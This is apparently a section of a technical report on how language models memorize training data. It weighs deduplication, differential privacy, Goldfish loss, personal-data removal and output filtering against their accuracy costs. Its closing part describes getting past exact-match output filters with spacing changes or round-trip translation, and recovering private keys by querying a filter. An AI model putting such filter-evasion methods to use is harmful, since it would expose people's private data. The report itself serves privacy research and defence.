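These figures are rough, because the copying estimate comes from a model with only 117 million parameters and the formula comes from experiments that repeated whole datasets rather than selected pages. The rate of copying after one exposure is very low, so even 22 times that rate may be acceptable for many kinds of text. But a developer who watches only the validation loss would see almost no harm in going from one exposure to four, even though copying might have increased ninefold.

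The right number of times to repeat a text in training depends on how much harm it would do if the model recited it. Reciting a public-domain encyclopedia does little harm, so a developer could repeat it several times while including personal pages and recent books only once. A quality classifier doesn't measure this harm, so a pipeline that sets repetitions by quality alone could repeat a well-written personal memoir as often as a chemistry textbook.

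## Methods that protect text that occurs once, and what they cost

The phone number on the hypothetical software page appears nowhere else, so deduplication leaves it in the training data. To protect the number, a developer can delete it before training, limit how much the model learns from any one page, or stop the finished system from printing it. The theory of rare examples predicts that limiting what a model learns from single pages will make it less accurate on rare subjects, unless the method separates useful details from useless ones.

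### Differential privacy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, give the standard definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record and any set *S* of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

Training involves chance, so the same dataset can produce different models. If ε is small, adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of producing any of them, so nobody can tell from the model with much confidence whether the record was in the dataset. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

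The usual method, DP-SGD, enforces this by changing how training updates the weights. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each batch, which is the change to the weights that would reduce the loss fastest. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each record and shrinks any that is longer than a set limit (clipping), which restricts how far one record can move the weights. It then adds random noise in proportion to the limit to hide each record's contribution. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss from all the steps to give ε, so the guarantee already allows for several epochs.

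Differential privacy counts each copy of a text as a separate record, so its guarantee is weaker for repeated text. Going from a dataset with *k* copies to one with none requires removing *k* records, and each removal can change a probability by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The guarantee therefore weakens from ε to *k*ε. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that copies cannot raise counterfactual memorization quite as far as this calculation allows, so *k*ε is an upper limit. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that developers still need deduplication when they train with differential privacy.

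*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose an attacker knows everything on the software page except the seven-digit phone number. One guess has a one in ten million chance of being right, and access to the model multiplies that chance by at most about $e^{k\varepsilon}$, ignoring δ, which is too small to matter here.

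| Sequences with the number | Weakened ε | Highest possible chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00007% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.004% |
| 7 | 14 | 12% |
| 10 | 20 | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and the real risk may be far lower. But seven copies is realistic, since Google's data mixture can include the same document up to seven times.

The limit is also higher for secrets that are easier to guess. With ε = 2 and one copy, it is about 2% for a birthday, because there are only 365 possibilities. Che and colleagues count anything the attacker can work out from the other training records as prior knowledge, so in their analysis differential privacy does not hide a phone number that also appears on another page.

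### The accuracy cost

Google ran the usual 50-token extraction test on VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, using about a million training samples. Google found no exact copies and no approximate copies within 10% by edit distance, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had some detectable memorization. Unlike the other methods in this section, differential privacy also gives a guarantee for strings too short for this test to detect.

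The model is much less capable than an ordinary one of its size.

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from its newer data and training recipe. Private training also took a lot of computation for a model with 1 billion parameters. Each of the 100,000 updates used about 518,000 sequences, because larger batches dilute the noise, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens.

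Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared VaultGemma with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained on the same data mixture. They asked both to write Wikipedia articles on scientific topics and used another language model to check each claim against the real article. About 40% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39%, although these articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43% and GPT-2 scored 28%, so private training had not entirely stopped VaultGemma from learning about new subjects.

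They also trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 epochs. Without private training, it learned facts that appeared once per epoch. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch, or 900 times in all. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times. These thresholds probably don't apply to large training runs, because the invented facts filled only 580 sentences per epoch, and the noise does the most harm when the dataset is small. But the results do show that private training can completely prevent a model from learning a rare fact. In the larger models, private training also increased the number of false statements, so the models did not just leave out what they had failed to learn.

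Applying differential privacy only to fine-tuning takes less compute, but it does not protect the pretraining text. It can also prevent the model from learning much. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on new articles about AI, the share of its claims about those topics that were correct rose from 33% to 38% without differential privacy, but was 32% with ε = 8. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that differential privacy gave the best protection for names in a 1-billion-parameter model, but no tested method stopped all leakage.

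### Why rare groups lose most

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the effect on rare groups by training classifiers on handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary classifier recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, a digit they had left at its usual frequency. A differentially private classifier, with ε of about 6.2, recognized 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s.

Clipping and noise both lowered accuracy on the 8s. Early in training, the average gradient for the 8s had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, so clipping them all to a length of 1 reduced the 8s' influence on the classifier far more. A batch of 256 images also contained only two or three 8s, too few to stand out from the noise. With clipping alone, accuracy on 8s was 93%, so most of the loss appeared only when the researchers added noise.

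The pattern is common but not universal. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a drop of 68 percentage points for a rare class and 7 for common ones, but on two census datasets the minority group did not always lose more. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model recognized reptiles well even though they were fairly rare.

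These results broadly agree with Feldman's theory, but the losses may be larger than the theory requires. Che and colleagues prove that if δ is zero, differential privacy limits scores like Feldman's memorization score to tanh(ε/2). In Feldman's example, a limit of 0.5 added 1.5 percentage points to the error, and that limit corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. At ε = 2 the limit is 0.76, which leaves considerable room to learn from single examples. Much of the loss may therefore come from DP-SGD rather than from differential privacy itself. If so, better algorithms could reduce it.

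### Deduplicating first can leak information

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) shows that removing near-duplicates can break the privacy guarantee it is supposed to support. A deduplication program keeps or removes a record depending on which similar records are in the collection. One person's photograph can therefore determine whether hundreds of other pictures reach the training set, and the trained model may reveal whether they did. DP-SGD hides the effect of changing one record in the data it trains on, but here changing one record in the original collection can change hundreds of records in that data.

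To measure this, the researchers added 256 pictures to an image dataset, each similar to a chosen photograph but not to one another. The deduplication program treated these pictures differently depending on whether the photograph was in the dataset. The researchers then trained private classifiers and tried to infer from them whether the photograph had been present. When the calculated ε was 1, the true ε for the whole process was at least 7.5, and when the calculated ε was 3, the true ε was at least 22.

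The attack requires someone to plant pictures in the collection, but the calculated ε is wrong for the original collection even if nobody does. Developers still have good reason to remove copies, since each one weakens the privacy guarantee, but they need to account for deduplication when they calculate ε. Removing exact copies of whole documents affects the guarantee much less, because adding one document to the collection can change at most one remaining document.

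### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, introduced, aims only to prevent long verbatim copies. The model reads the whole text during training, but the loss skips some of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i\log\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

$G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens not skipped. Since the model never learns to predict the skipped tokens in that passage, it has to guess them when it generates text, and one wrong guess usually makes its output diverge from the passage.

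If the program chose new tokens to skip each time, the model would eventually train on every token in a repeated passage. The program therefore hashes the preceding tokens (13 in Hans and colleagues' version) and skips the next one if the result falls below a threshold, so identical passages always have the same gaps.

The protection is stronger for longer passages. In Hans and colleagues' illustration, a model gives each learned token a probability of 99.9% and each skipped token 95%. Skipping a third of the tokens lowers the chance of reproducing a 256-token passage from 77% to 1%, but lowers the chance for a 16-token passage only from 98% to 75%.

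They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. It memorized 84 of them word for word with ordinary training, and none when training skipped a quarter of the tokens. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that the method also works with models of 70 and 405 billion parameters when it skips half the tokens. Copying rose slightly in the largest model, probably because its original training had already taught it some of the skipped tokens.

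The Swiss *Apertus* models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, used a much milder version that skips 2% of tokens. Their developers inserted excerpts from public-domain books in Project Gutenberg into the training data between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted the models with the openings and measured how much of the next 500 tokens matched the real text in the same order. For the larger model, with a 500-token prompt and greedy decoding, the average score was 0.178 for excerpts it had never seen and 0.188 for those it had seen 128 times. Greedy decoding often made the models repeat themselves, which could have hidden memorization, but random sampling gave similar scores without the repetition.

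The Apertus team did not train a second model with ordinary loss for comparison, so dilution in 15 trillion tokens may explain part of the result. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) makes this comparison on a smaller scale. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most excerpts, while models trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

Apertus reproduced some famous works. Of 10,672 excerpts, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all 22 came from texts such as the Bible, the US Constitution and Shakespeare's plays, which appear in many versions on the web. A different line break changes the hash and therefore the gaps, so the model can learn from one version the tokens that another leaves out. Apertus hashes the 50 preceding tokens, so one changed token can alter the gaps across the next 50 positions. With a shorter window, a changed token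 would affect fewer positions, but the gaps could stop the model from learning common phrases.

Short secrets get little protection. If the program skips 2% of tokens, it has an 82% chance of skipping none of the ten in the phone number. Goldfish loss also does not hide whether a text was in the training data. With a quarter or a third of tokens skipped, one of Hans and colleagues' tests still identified more than 60% of the repeated training texts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other texts.

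The same weakness limits the harm to accuracy, because a model can still learn most facts from a single page. Hans and colleagues found no consistent drop on standard benchmarks. The main drawback is that a model that skips a quarter of the tokens must train on a third more text to learn the same amount. Goldfish loss is a practical way to keep a model from memorizing wording while it still learns facts, though it comes with no guarantee.

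### Removing personal data

Deleting a secret before training protects it however many times it occurs, provided the developer can find it. The Apertus team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, which have standard formats that a program can recognize, and replaced them with neutral markers. The team did not search for phone numbers, so the one on the software page would have stayed. It also made no replacements in its code and mathematics datasets, because ordinary material there often looks like personal data.

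Names, medical histories and family circumstances have no fixed format, and a few harmless details can identify someone when combined. Deleting every name would remove much of this information, but also most of what a model could learn about public figures.

A developer can recognize that a bank account number is useless for predicting other text, so Feldman's argument is not a reason to keep it. Deleting the number should barely reduce accuracy, whereas deleting the only page about a rare disease would remove useful information.

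Developers can also try to remove memorized text after training. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds and deletes the weights a model needs to reproduce particular sequences but not to predict other text. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this cut the share of deliberately altered sequences that the model could reproduce from 13% to zero, with hardly any increase in perplexity. But the method requires a list of the memorized sequences, which a developer is unlikely to have for secrets that occur once.

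### Filtering the output

An output filter compares what a model is about to print with its training data. In the version that Debenedetti and colleagues describe, a Bloom filter stores every training sequence of a certain length, such as 20 tokens. If the next token would complete one of these sequences, the system prints the most probable alternative that doesn't. This works equally well whether a text appears once or a thousand times in the training data, but it can block legitimate quotations and standard licences. Because the filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, it doesn't reduce accuracy on rare subjects, but it also offers no protection once someone can download the model and run it without the filter.

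Small changes to text are enough to get it past an exact-match filter. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, describe experiments in which output passed such filters when the model put two spaces between words or translated the text into another language and back. A ten-token phone number is also too short for a 20-token filter to catch.

A filter can even reveal text that the model never memorized. If a system blocks a phrase that would be the obvious continuation of the prompt, the phrase is probably in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to estimate that GitHub had last collected data for Copilot, its programming assistant, in October 2021. In a simulation, they added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to a filter but not to the model's training data, and recovered about 90% of them through repeated queries. Deleting the keys from the data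 before building the filter would have prevented the leak, but training the model with differential privacy would not, because the keys leaked through the filter.

| Method | What it protects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Text with many copies that the program can match | Text that occurs once; many near-copies | Usually little or no loss of quality |
| Differential privacy | Every record, to a degree set by ε | Text with many copies; facts that other records reveal | Large loss of accuracy, often worst for rare groups; heavy computation |
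| Goldfish loss | Long passages, even with many identical copies | Short secrets; copies with different formatting; membership | From 2% to a third more training text |
| Removing personal data | Anything the search recognizes, even if it occurs once | Names and details without a fixed format | Some useful text deleted by mistake |
| Output filter | Exact copies above a set length | Near-copies; short secrets; downloaded models; membership | Storage; blocked quotations |
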